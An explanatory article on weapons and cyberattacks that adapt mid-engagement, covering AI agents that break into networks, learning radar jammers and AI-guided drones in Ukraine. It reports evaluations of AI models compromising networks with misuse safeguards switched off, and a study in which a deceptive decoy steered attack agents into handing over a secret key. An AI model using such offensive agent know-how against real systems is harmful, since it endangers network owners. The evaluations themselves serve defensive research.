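# Weapons and cyberattacks that adapt in real time

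## What it means for a weapon to adapt during an attack

An adaptive weapon changes what it does in response to its target. The term covers physical weapons, such as missiles, drones and radar jammers, as well as software that breaks into computers. In both fields, people have long done most of the adapting. Between attacks, engineers study what failed, change the design and send out a new version. Some newer systems change their plan during an attack. This may make the attack more likely to succeed. Stopping one attack may also help the defender less than it used to, because the next may look different. The size of both effects depends on details that the word "adaptive" often leaves out.

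An engagement is one continuous encounter between an attacking system and its target, from first contact to success, failure or withdrawal. When the attacker adapts only between engagements, the defender can use the same pause to adapt, but it may have no pause if the attacker adapts during one.

Autonomy is different from adaptation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A landmine arguably meets that definition, though it never adapts. A drone under a pilot's control is not autonomous, but it adapts from second to second because the pilot adjusts what it does.

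### Terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an outsider can misuse. An exploit is a way to use the flaw to break in, and a patch is an update that removes the flaw. A patch gives no protection until it is installed, so every organisation has a patching window, which is the time between a flaw becoming public and that organisation installing the patch. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another.

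An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model issues a command, reads the result and chooses its next step, repeating this loop until it reaches the goal or stops without reaching it. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, normally stay the same throughout. An agent can therefore change its plan many times in an hour without permanently learning anything.

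It also matters who controls the model's parameters. Attackers can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can watch for misuse and ban accounts. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission or supervision. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that release is irreversible, since the developer can no longer monitor the copies or withdraw them. An agent that depends on a closed model can therefore lose access mid-attack, while only the target's defences can stop one that runs on an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the best open-weight models performed about as well at computer attacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to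 ten months.

### Four kinds of adaptation

The simplest system that people call adaptive is a fixed program that reacts. It can be very fast and effective, but all its possible responses are set before the attack begins. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the example of a landmine that detonates if the weight on it falls between two set values. Much more elaborate weapons work on the same principle. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems generally run on simple rules, not artificial intelligence. The counterpart in computing is a scripted attack tool that works through predefined steps. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in security, describes most earlier automation as scripts of this kind, which people have to rewrite by hand when the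 steps stop working.

Run-time adaptation means changing the plan during an engagement in response to what the system observes, while the underlying model stays the same. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile, as a physical example. Its control software combines sensor data with a model of how the world behaves and a numerical measure of the goal to compare possible routes. It then takes the quickest and most efficient one to a target that people have already chosen. Nobody programmed that route in advance. Among computer attacks, the standard example is the AI agent. The experimental worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), for instance, carries an agent that pursues several hypotheses about how to get in and drops those that the target's responses suggest are wrong. These changes last only for the engagement, so the next Meteor fired starts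 with the same software as the last.

In online learning, a system's stored parameters change while it is in use. For example, a gun that misses behind a moving vehicle could correct its aiming model, so that it aims a better distance ahead of every later target. Lawyers call this in situ learning, and it troubles them because the legal review that a state makes before first using a new weapon examines behaviour that may later change. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated network attacker that also learned this way, adjusting its parameters after each batch of practice attacks on an unfamiliar network.

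Retraining between missions puts people back into the process. Developers collect camera footage from drones that missed, retrain the recognition software on it, and load the new version into the next batch. An older practice on ships with the American Aegis air-defence system is loosely similar. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the coming mission before each deployment and prepares packages of automatic behaviour for the captain to switch on. The board changes settings rather than training software, but people still make the changes in advance. In research on cyberattacks, Lukáš and colleagues trained a set of smaller models on 13,109 moves that an AI agent had made in earlier simulated attacks, then froze the models' parameters before the test.

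Of these four, only online learning can make a system self-improving, in the sense that its own competence rises with experience and without people retraining it. If a drone fleet gets better every month because engineers retrain it, the improvement comes from the engineers. An AI agent that finds its way round an obstacle is no better prepared for the next target. A change in parameters is not enough either. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, whom Boulanin and Verbruggen quote, counts a change as learning only if it raises expected future performance, and he doubts that adding a record to a database qualifies. But an agent that kept notes from one engagement and read them before the next might get better even though its parameters stayed the same. If it did, it would be fair to call the whole system, including the notes, self-improving.

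The technique used to build a system does not determine whether it keeps learning in use. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on automated network defence, usefully sorts defensive programs by method into scripted programs, planners, language-model agents, and programs that use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a numerical reward. But a program built by reinforcement learning may be frozen on delivery or may keep learning in use, and the difference is large for a defender.

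### The kinds side by side

Lukáš and colleagues offer the most direct comparison for computer attacks. They simulated a company network in which the attacker starts on an ordinary office machine and has 100 steps to find a server, take its data and send it out. Most of the attacking programs trained on five versions of the network, and all of them were then tested on a sixth. The six versions had the same security flaws and differed only in the machines' numerical addresses.

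| Attacking program | What could change on the new network | Success there |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among valid moves | Nothing | 6% |
| Fixed policy that reads raw addresses | Nothing | 0% |
| Two fixed policies using hand-made features | Nothing | 2% and 3% |
| Fixed policy that works with machine roles | Nothing | 66% |
| Language model with smaller models trained on recorded attacks | The plan | 52% |
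| Online learning, first method (MAML) | Parameters | 40% |
| Online learning, second method (Reptile) | Parameters | 3% |
| AI agent with an open-weight model | The plan | 95% |

A fixed policy is in effect a very large set of if–then rules learned in training rather than written by a programmer. The policy that read raw addresses won every time on its five training networks but never won with new addresses, because its encoding placed identical situations far apart whenever the numbers differed. It was so brittle that it failed after a renumbering that a human intruder would hardly notice.

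Online learning recovered some of the loss, but the 40% score overstates its success because it excludes the 150 practice attacks the program first made on the new network. The closest frozen comparison, which used the same features, scored 2% or 3%. However, it had trained on 5,000 simulated attacks, compared with 100,000 for the online learner, so the whole difference can't be attributed to learning during the attack. The other online learner changed its parameters but did not improve, and it did worse than random choice.

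The AI agent needed no practice and took 31 steps on average. It kept a record of its last ten actions and their results, but its parameters did not change. In 12 of its 13 failures, it got stuck on invalid commands until its allowance ran out. The fixed policy that worked with roles ("a controlled machine offering this service") instead of addresses also beat both online learners. So on this test, a program's existing general knowledge helped more than the ability to rewrite itself. The test was mild, with one change to the network and no active defender. With an active defender, each of the 150 practice attacks could have raised the alarm.

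### The feedback loop

Run-time adaptation and online learning both depend on a loop of acting, observing the result, judging what it means and choosing the next action. The American military strategist John Boyd described combat as a similar cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action. Feldman and colleagues expect each side in a contest between automated systems to try to "turn inside" the other's cycle, which means completing its own before the opponent has finished reacting to the previous move. How useful the loop is to an attacker depends on how long each pass takes, how good the feedback is, and how many tries the attacker gets before the defender notices and ends the engagement.

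The time each loop takes limits how many attempts an attacker can make. In ten minutes, an attacker gets two attempts if each loop takes five minutes, and five if each takes two. Feldman and colleagues compare automated combat to hand-to-hand fighting, where the exchange of blows leaves no time to search for new solutions and a rehearsed reflex wins. That is one reason to expect weapons that must stop a missile seconds before impact to keep using fixed rules. An AI agent is slow by comparison because it has to run a large model at every step, but the delay matters much less in a break-in that can last hours or days.

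The feedback an attack adapts to can be thin, ambiguous or false. To test the effect of false feedback, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, built a web application with one real vulnerability and a decoy that adjusted its answers to the attacker's behaviour so as to look more and more promising. They ran eight publicly available attack agents, each with two language models, three times per set-up, for 48 runs each. Attacks succeeded in 95.8% of runs with no defence, about 92% with a decoy that always gave the same answer, and 79.2% with the adjusting decoy. In 18.8% of runs, the adjusting decoy also tricked the agent into handing over a secret access key from the attacker's own computer.

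Two of the eight agents accounted for six of the eight successes that the decoy prevented, and they were the only ones to give up a key. Some of the others resisted because their language model recognised the request as a trap, and one because its tools ran in an isolated space with no access to the key. The experiment shows that a defender can steer an attack through the feedback it relies on, but it tested only one vulnerability, with three runs per combination, so it provides little evidence of how often this would work.

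Laboratory tests have most often left out the number of tries an attacker gets before being detected. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that a model made by Anthropic had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, work that would take a human expert about 20 hours. By May the figure was 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the model could fail as often as its computing budget allowed.

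AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder test, on a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. Two OpenAI models, with their misuse safeguards switched off, broke into the network in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. A fixed script could not have contained the routes the two models found, so the result is strong evidence that run-time adaptation is no longer limited to a prepared list of methods.

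Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND Corporation study, that useful assessments of such attacks now probably need defenders who can detect and counter them. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacking agent with and without a defending agent on the same networks. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the best defensive arrangement cut the attacker's success from 100% to zero. On a more complex simulated enterprise network, the attacker moved three times more slowly and compromised 45% fewer machines, but it still got in. Several of these researchers work for a company that sells security agents. The defenders also repaired weaknesses as well as hunting for the intruder, so the figures do not show the effect of detection alone.

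One of their results shows that detection limits the number of tries only if the defender can act on it. On the enterprise network, a smaller defending model spotted the intruder ten times faster than the larger one had, but then failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how these quantities interact. Suppose that a single method of attack succeeds against 30% of targets. An attacker who has five such methods, each independent of the others, and tries them in turn fails only if all five fail:

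1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

The attack now succeeds against 83% of targets. Suppose the defenders then remove one method everywhere, for example by installing a patch. The success rate of an attack that relied on that method alone falls from 30% to zero. An attacker with five methods has four left and still succeeds against 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of targets. Removing any one method therefore lowers this attacker's success rate by only about seven percentage points.

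Detection alters the picture. Let every failed try carry a 50% chance that the defender notices and ends the engagement. The attacker reaches the second method only if the first one fails and the failure passes unnoticed, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The chance of reaching the third is 0.35², and so on:

0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + 0.35³ + 0.35⁴) = 0.46

When the defender notices half of all failed tries, an attacker with five methods succeeds against 46% of targets. Two methods would give 41%, and an unlimited supply would still give only 46%, because the attacker seldom goes undetected long enough to use the extra methods. If the defender notices only one failure in ten, the five methods succeed against 73%. In this example, catching half of all failed tries lowers the attacker's success rate far more than removing a single method does.

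None of these calculations requires adaptation. A fixed script that tried five methods in a set order would do just as well. Feedback helps the attacker choose a better method. If the attacker could observe the target without any risk of detection and see which of the five methods would work, it would make no failed tries, and its success rate would rise from 46% back to 83% even against the watchful defender. With real feedback, the success rate falls somewhere between those two figures, though deceptive feedback can push it below 46% by leading the attacker to waste tries on methods that had no chance.

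These figures also hold only if the methods are independent, which they rarely are. A well-run organisation that resists one method is more likely to resist the others. Suppose each method works against half of neglected targets and a tenth of well-kept ones, and the two groups are equal in size. A single method still succeeds against 30% of targets on average. Five methods together succeed against 97% of the neglected targets and 41% of the well-kept ones, or 69% overall, rather than the 83% expected if the methods were independent. In the extreme case, where 30% of targets are vulnerable to every method and the rest to none, the other four methods add nothing to the first.

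Correlation also makes repairs more effective. If three of the five methods rely on the same flaw, one patch removes all three, and the attack's chance of success drops to 51% even if the remaining two are independent. Attackers who all use the same language model may have this problem without noticing, since copies of one model will tend to produce the same methods. Defenders can have it too. Feldman and colleagues warn that when many systems rely on one "best" model, they share a single point of failure, so an opponent who finds a weakness in one copy has found it in all of them.

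## Jammers that learn during an engagement

A radar sends out radio pulses and locates an aircraft from the echoes. To defeat it, the aircraft can carry a jammer, which transmits noise to drown out the echoes or adds false ones. Other jammers disrupt radio links. No single jamming signal works against every radar and radio, so someone has to find out what works against an unfamiliar one. In cognitive electronic warfare, the jammer finds this out itself during the engagement. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the US Air Force, defines the term as machine learning that lets aircraft learn, reprogram themselves and counter threats in flight. A jammer can make thousands of attempts in one encounter and a missile only one, so jamming suits online learning better than most physical attacks do.

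### Recording, analysing and reprogramming

For decades, identifying a radar was "a memory game", as Vedula and colleagues put it. A receiver measured a few features of the signal, such as average frequency and pulse length, and compared them with a library of known radars. If it found a match, the aircraft used the countermeasure that engineers had prepared for that radar. Otherwise, the aircraft brought back a recording so analysts could work out what had produced the signal. Programmers then added the radar to the library, testers checked the new version, and ground crews loaded it onto aircraft.

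In 2021, Vedula and colleagues asked the people who do this work how long each step takes. The answers are estimates, not measured times.

| Step | Emergency | Typical | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analysing the signal | Up to 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Studying the transmitter behind it | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Updating the threat library | Within 1 week | 6 months | Never, if the intelligence is missing |
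| Testing an update for the F-16 fighter | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Loading the update | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or not at all |

Such a process could keep up when a radar's hardware largely determined its signal. A software-defined radar generates its signal in software, so it can produce a waveform (a pattern of transmission) that nobody has recorded and then quickly switch to another. Some radars spread their power so thinly that the signal resembles noise, and others imitate commercial radio traffic. Vedula and colleagues conclude that aircraft need updates within seconds to minutes.

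The human process of developing new waveforms has become faster. Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) describes a cycle that took weeks to months in the Cold War and now has to take days or even hours. The Air Force wing responsible had halved the time in some cases. But even an update that takes hours will usually arrive after the engagement has ended.

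### DARPA's two programmes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, began two programmes to move this work from the laboratory onto aircraft or into the field. One of them, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), opened with a call for proposals in July 2010. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (2010), its targets were wireless links that adjust automatically to interference, including battlefield radios, command networks and the mobile phones that set off roadside bombs. According to DARPA's *BLADE*, a system had to detect and characterise a new radio threat, build a countermeasure, and use changes it could observe over the air to judge the damage.

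Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) followed in 2012 and applied the same idea to radars. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012) reported that the program aimed to generate countermeasures against unknown or ambiguous radar signals in near real time. DARPA listed four steps: pick out the unknown radar from other signals, deduce what threat it poses, transmit a countermeasure, and assess the effect from the radar's visible behaviour.

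Few results have been published. Lockheed Martin (2016) announced in June that it and DARPA had demonstrated BLADE in a series of airborne tests. The company said the system learned to counter adaptive communications "in minutes, not months". For ARC, DARPA paid two teams. One was BAE Systems, which promised a prototype in the second phase (*New Intelligent EW System to Counter Evolving Radar Threats*, 2014). The other planned to run software from the contractor Leidos on jamming hardware made by Exelis, under a subcontract valued at up to $15.6 million (ASDNews, *Exelis, Leidos Continue Work to Counter Future Radar Threats*, 2015).

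By November 2016 BAE had completed its second phase. Its programme manager, Louis Trebaol, said the system had characterised and countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test, in which the jammer and the threat respond to each other. Breaking Defense's *DARPA ups funding for autonomous electronic warfare work* (2016) reported his statement and a further $13.3 million in funding, partly to test the technology against the most advanced American radars. BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* named fifth-generation fighter jets as an intended platform.

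The contract values show only that DARPA thought the work worth continuing. BLADE's flight tests are better evidence because they took place outside the laboratory, but neither company gave a success rate with its announcement. Without a success rate or a comparison with an ordinary jammer on the same task, readers cannot tell how much the learning contributed. Vedula and colleagues, writing after both tests, classed the two programmes as "adaptive" systems, which are narrower than cognitive ones and need less data. They judged the full use of AI in this field to be at an early stage.

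### What is in service

In March 2021, nearly five years after Lockheed Martin's announcement, the Air Force asked companies for cognitive technology for its F-15 fighter. According to Vedula and colleagues, it wanted something at least as mature as a laboratory bench model. This suggests that no proven system was ready to install.

Colonel Larry Fenner, who commanded the Air Force wing that reprograms these systems, said in November 2024 that cognitive electronic warfare was not "there yet". *Air Force Electronic Warfare Chief Sees Limits to AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that no component on an aircraft could do in flight everything that his staff did at the rear. Fenner thought AI could sooner be used to pick out unusual signals for his engineers to work on. This would speed up reprogramming, but people would still do it between missions, and the data would still have to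 be transmitted. Fenner expected that to be difficult in the Pacific, where China would try to cut American communications.

In September 2025, Fenner's staff were still designing, testing and refining waveforms themselves, according to Breaking Defense. On 8 December 2026, the Air Force's acting acquisition chief, William Bailey, listed software to characterise "novel, ambiguous and dynamic" transmitters among the service's development efforts. Bailey also asked industry for cognitive algorithms that the Air Force could test, explain and update securely (Harper, 2026, *‘Integration is harder than invention’*). After characterising a transmitter, the jammer must still find a response that works.

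Jammers that have been flown or deployed don't necessarily learn during an engagement. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *New combat pod system wakes up with software updates during test* describes an assessment of Angry Kitten, a pod that imitates enemy jamming in tests and training. The assessment demonstrated rapid reprogramming between flights, not learning during a flight. The Navy has deployed its Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band, but deployment doesn't show that the jammer learns either. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Weapons Tester Says Next-Gen Jammer Issues Now Software Related*, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester was still reporting reliability problems in its software.

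It is harder to tell whether jammers in the war in Ukraine learn during an engagement. MacDonald and Nikolaienko (2026), in *The Silent Electronic Battleground Shaping the Future of Warfare*, report that both sides change radio frequencies to jam and avoid each other, and increasingly use AI to do it. That AI might learn during an engagement, but it might also be a fixed program that recognises signals, or software that helps engineers between attacks. A Ukrainian unit called Night Watch says its Lima system brought down two Russian ballistic missiles with a radio signal. That would be an impressive result for jamming, but a system that doesn't learn could have produced it.

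Public evidence up to December 2026 indicates that people are reprogramming jammers faster and that developers are still working on jammers that learn in flight. It does not confirm that any jammer that learns in flight has been fielded. A classified one may exist, since even the level of disruption that the Air Force requires from a new waveform is secret.

### Learning as a bandit problem

Choosing a jamming action without knowing which one will work is the same problem as choosing among slot machines with different, unknown chances of paying out. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit," an old nickname for a slot machine. A gambler wastes turns on poor machines but can't identify the best one without trying the others.

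Suppose the learner makes T tries, and let aₜ be the action it chooses on try t. Each action a has a success rate μ(a), which the learner doesn't know, and μ* is the highest of these rates. The learner's regret is the expected number of successes it loses by not having known the best action from the start:

R(T) = Tμ* − Σμ(aₜ)

The sum runs over all T tries. A learner with perfect knowledge would have zero regret, while the regret of one that kept choosing at random would grow in proportion to T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per try shrinks towards zero, which is what mathematicians usually mean when they say such a program learns.

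Take three actions, A, B and C, which succeed in 20%, 50% and 80% of tries. Suppose the learner tries each one ten times and then stays with whichever did best. If that is C, then over 100 tries:

R(100) = 100 × 0.8 − (10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.8) = 80 − 71 = 9

Over 100 tries, the learner can expect 71 successes, compared with 50 for random choice and 80 for perfect knowledge. It falls short of perfect knowledge only in the first 30 tries, where it gets 15 successes instead of 24. If the engagement ends there, it has done no better than random choice. Over 1,000 tries, those nine lost successes would be about 1% of the total.

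Even after trying each action ten times, the learner may pick the wrong one. In about 8% of cases B will look better than C by luck, and the learner then loses another 21 successes over the remaining 70 tries. This raises average regret to between 10 and 11. Trying each action only three times reduces the successes lost to exploring from 9 to 2.7, but the learner then picks the wrong action a quarter of the time, so average regret is almost the same.

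Better methods keep exploring, but less often over time. One standard rule picks the action with the highest score, which is the action's success rate so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of tries and n is the number of tries of that action. After ten tries of each action, the bonus is still about 0.82, much larger than the difference of 0.3 between B and C, so the learner will keep testing both for a long time.

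Amuru, Tekin and colleagues (2014), in *Jamming Bandits*, applied this rule to a simulated jammer that knew nothing in advance about the radio link. Some of its settings could take any value in a range, so it tested a coarse grid of values and refined the grid in later rounds. They proved that its average regret falls towards zero, and in simulation it approached the performance of a jammer with full knowledge. Against an opponent that never changed, it needed more than 50,000 steps of one packet each. A version that discarded poor actions early needed about 10,000, which would take ten seconds on a link carrying 1,000 packets a second and nearly 17 minutes on one carrying ten.

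A wider choice of actions may contain a better one, but it takes longer to search. *Linear Jamming Bandits* (2022) addresses this by treating similar actions as evidence about one another and by letting the jammer start with what it already knows about the opponent. Prior knowledge can save many tries, as it helped the AI agent that beat both online learners in Lukáš and colleagues' simulated network attacks. But this knowledge is hard to get. Vedula and colleagues found that developers lacked well-labelled recordings of real signals, and thought this might be the biggest obstacle to effective cognitive electronic warfare.

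### An opponent that changes

The calculation above assumes that the three success rates stay put. Suppose instead that the opponent changes its behaviour every D tries, making a different action the best one, and that the learner notices at once and starts again. It spends the first 30 tries exploring, with the same average result as random choice, and benefits only from what remains. Leaving aside unlucky picks, its gain over random choice in each period is:

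0.3 × (D − 30)

When the opponent makes a change every 100 tries, the learner gains 21 successes per period. When the changes come every 40 tries, it gains three, and when they come every 30 or fewer, it gains none. A faster learner would lower that threshold, so the opponent's speed matters only relative to the learner's.

A learner that doesn't detect the change can do worse than random choice. Suppose it has made its 100 tries, and C has succeeded in 64 of 80. The opponent then changes so that C works only 20% of the time and A works 80%. If the learner keeps choosing the option with the best overall record, C's average takes another 80 tries to fall to B's 50%. The learner gets 16 successes in those tries, when random choice would have given it 40. It then moves to B and may never return to A, because A's ten early tries went badly.

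The jammer in Amuru and colleagues' simulation couldn't follow an opponent that changed rapidly, because it gave old results as much weight as new ones. They corrected this by having it learn from a recent window of 25,000 steps, although its performance dropped regularly, whenever it started afresh. They also stopped discarding poor actions early, since an action that fails now may work after the next change. In one of their harder tests, the jammer kept up reasonably well with two opponents that adjusted their power using the previous 50,000 and 30,000 steps respectively. Both periods are longer than the 10,000 steps that the team's quickest method had needed against a fixed opponent, so the test provides little evidence of how the jammer would perform against opponents that change much faster.

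BLADE's timescale of "minutes, not months" would be fast enough against a radio that keeps its settings for an hour, but a software-defined radar that changes its waveform every few seconds could make what the jammer had learned obsolete before the jammer used it.

The exception is an opponent that switches at random among a few habits, always with the same odds. Its average behavior is stable, so the learner can find the action that does best against the mixture. Amuru and colleagues proved that their jammer learns at the same mathematical rate in this case. The jammer would have nothing to learn only if the opponent balanced its habits so that every action did equally well on average.

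### Feedback that the jammer cannot trust

Unlike the gambler in the bandit problem, who sees whether the machine pays out, a jammer often can't see whether it succeeded, because the effect takes place inside the opponent's receiver. Amuru and colleagues simulated a jammer that listened for the short acknowledgements a receiving radio sends back after each packet, and inferred from them how many packets it had spoiled. If the opponent hid or stopped sending these acknowledgements, the jammer would lose its only measure of success.

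Radars usually reveal less about whether jamming has worked. ARC's designers intended to judge success from the radar's observable behaviour, but that behaviour is ambiguous. A radar that has lost an aircraft may keep transmitting as before, and one that changes its signal may be recovering from the jamming or starting another task.

Even accidental errors in judging whether an action worked slow a jammer's learning a great deal. If the jammer judges each result correctly only 70% of the time, actions that succeed in 20%, 50% and 80% of tries will appear to succeed in 38%, 50% and 62%. The gap between the best two shrinks from 30 percentage points to 12. Because the number of tries needed to tell them apart rises roughly with the inverse square of the gap, the jammer needs about seven times as many. If it judges only half the results correctly, all three actions appear to succeed equally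 often, and it can't learn which is best.

An opponent can exploit this by behaving normally when the jamming works and appearing to struggle when it doesn't. In the three-action example, a perfect deception would make A look 80% effective and C only 20%. The learner would settle on A and get 29 real successes in 100 tries, fewer than the 50 it would get by choosing at random. The adjusting decoy described earlier, which Wang and colleagues built against AI agents, exploited the same weakness.

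Amuru and colleagues left for future work the case where the opponent responds to the jammer's choices. Other researchers have developed bandit methods for this case, which choose partly at random so that the opponent can't predict the next action. Their regret, which compares their performance with that of the best single action in hindsight, still grows more slowly than the number of tries. But that action may be a poor standard when the opponent keeps changing. The guarantee on regret also requires the learner to see the true result of each action, and a deceptive opponent falsifies what the learner sees.

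Deceiving the jammer also makes the radar crew's own job harder. The crew must know which jamming is working, and must appear to be operating normally while it can't see its target. To make useless jamming look effective, it may have to break off tracking that was going well. The jammer's side can look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as whether a missile fired at the aircraft misses, but no aircraft can collect enough of those results to learn from them.

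## Combat drones and aircraft retrained between missions

A one-way attack drone is usually destroyed on its first attack, whether it hits or misses, so unlike a jammer, it can't learn from a miss. These drones have still improved quickly during the war in Ukraine because people retrain their software between missions. The AI that has flown fighter jets in American and Swedish tests improves in much the same way. During a mission, these systems adapt by changing their plans, but no public account up to December 2026 confirms that any of them changes its own parameters.

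### Guidance after the link fails

A typical attack drone in Ukraine is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers for its March 2025 report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The report describes portable Russian jammers that cover a radius of 200–300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position, so the pilot tends to lose control in the last seconds of the attack, when steering matters most.

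An onboard guidance module, usually smaller than a bar of soap, takes over for the final approach. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes one that costs about $50 to $100. The pilot finds a target on the screen and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline as it moves. Recognition software in combat works from about a kilometre away on average, well outside the jammer's radius, so the drone can continue its attack even if it loses the link to the pilot.

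This is run-time adaptation. The drone corrects for a gust of wind or a truck that turns, but a tracker that confuses a truck with its shadow will make the same mistake on the next flight. Such a drone also isn't an autonomous weapon system in the ICRC's sense, because a person has already chosen the target.

In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot describes a strike 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank and says, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* calls jamming impossible once the drone has locked on. That may be true of jamming the radio link, but a defender can still use nets, decoys or gunfire. Jamming also still works if it starts early enough to stop the pilot from finding a target.

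Russian developers have had mixed results with the same idea. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), Russia's Lancet-3 drones reportedly had faults in their lock-on mode in late 2023 and early 2024. Footage from January 2024 showed one locking on to an armoured vehicle and veering away at the last moment. The Russian and Ukrainian armies then put more effort into drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which solves the jamming problem without AI.

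Guidance software reappeared on longer-range Russian drones. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed attack drone with a camera and an AI module to 19 June 2025. That October, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a Russian drone that Frontliner describes as identifying and selecting its own targets. Ukraine's Arms Monitor dates the V2U's first observed use to February 2025. If Frontliner's description is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon system. That doesn't show that it learns, because it could choose targets with a recognition model that engineers trained beforehand.

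### What the hit rates measure

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, although a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold. The starting rate also depends heavily on the pilot. Operators at the front told CSIS that cheap FPV drones usually succeed on 10–15% of missions, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. A 70–80% success rate is 1.4 to 2.7 times what those skilled pilots achieve.

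Other figures come from sources with an interest in the result. The Fourth Law says its TFL-1 module makes a drone four times more likely to hit its target, according to Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026). United24 Media, which the Ukrainian government backs, repeats a claim that AI-assisted targeting makes inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that manual hit rates had fallen to 30–50% and predicted about 80% for drones with AI, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. None of these figures comes with a count of flights or a comparison under matched conditions.

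The success rate also depends on which flights it includes. A module that takes over after lock-on can't help a drone lost before then. If 40% of drones crash, lose their link or fall to gunfire before the pilot finds a target, even perfect guidance can't raise the overall success rate above 60%. So for a reported rate of 70–80%, either at least that share of drones reach lock-on or the figure leaves out earlier losses. A hit may also fail to destroy the target, since CSIS notes that these systems strike within a "reasonable radius" and can't reliably pick out a tank's weak point.

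Still, the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt. An attacker needs an average of about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate, and 1.3 at 75%. This matches CSIS's finding that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine, though both sets of figures probably come from the same interviews.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, or about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In July 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) described AI guidance in large-scale use, on short-range quadcopters from 2025 and on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones from 2026. Axe says Ukraine builds millions of these quadcopters and tens of thousands of the middle-strike drones a year, but doesn't say how many have AI guidance. The numbers are smaller in air defence, where a June *New York Times* report by Maria Varenikova, reproduced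 by the blogger JL (2026), counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November.

In September 2026, the Ukrainian news agency УНН wrote in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that AI could not yet fully replace the human operator. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026) in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

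### From combat footage to new software

A recognition model becomes outdated when the war changes what appears in its camera footage. In 2022 a volunteer team called Avengers, now part of Ukraine's defence ministry, trained models to spot Russian vehicles using footage from fixed cameras along main roads. Then Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and stopped driving freely along those roads. The models became much less useful, and the team had to start again with drone footage, in which vehicles appear at different sizes and from different angles.

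CSIS reports that Avengers next built one large military dataset from footage that people label by common rules, which cover details such as resolution and season. Avengers uses a second dataset, which shares no material with the first, only for testing. It might include pictures of a given tank repainted, under a net or hidden in bushes. The team found that several small models, each for a particular kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one. Small models also fit on cheap chips and take less time to retrain. Approved companies can train their own models on selected footage inside the ministry's protected system, so a drone maker can ask for video that matches its own camera and usual altitude.

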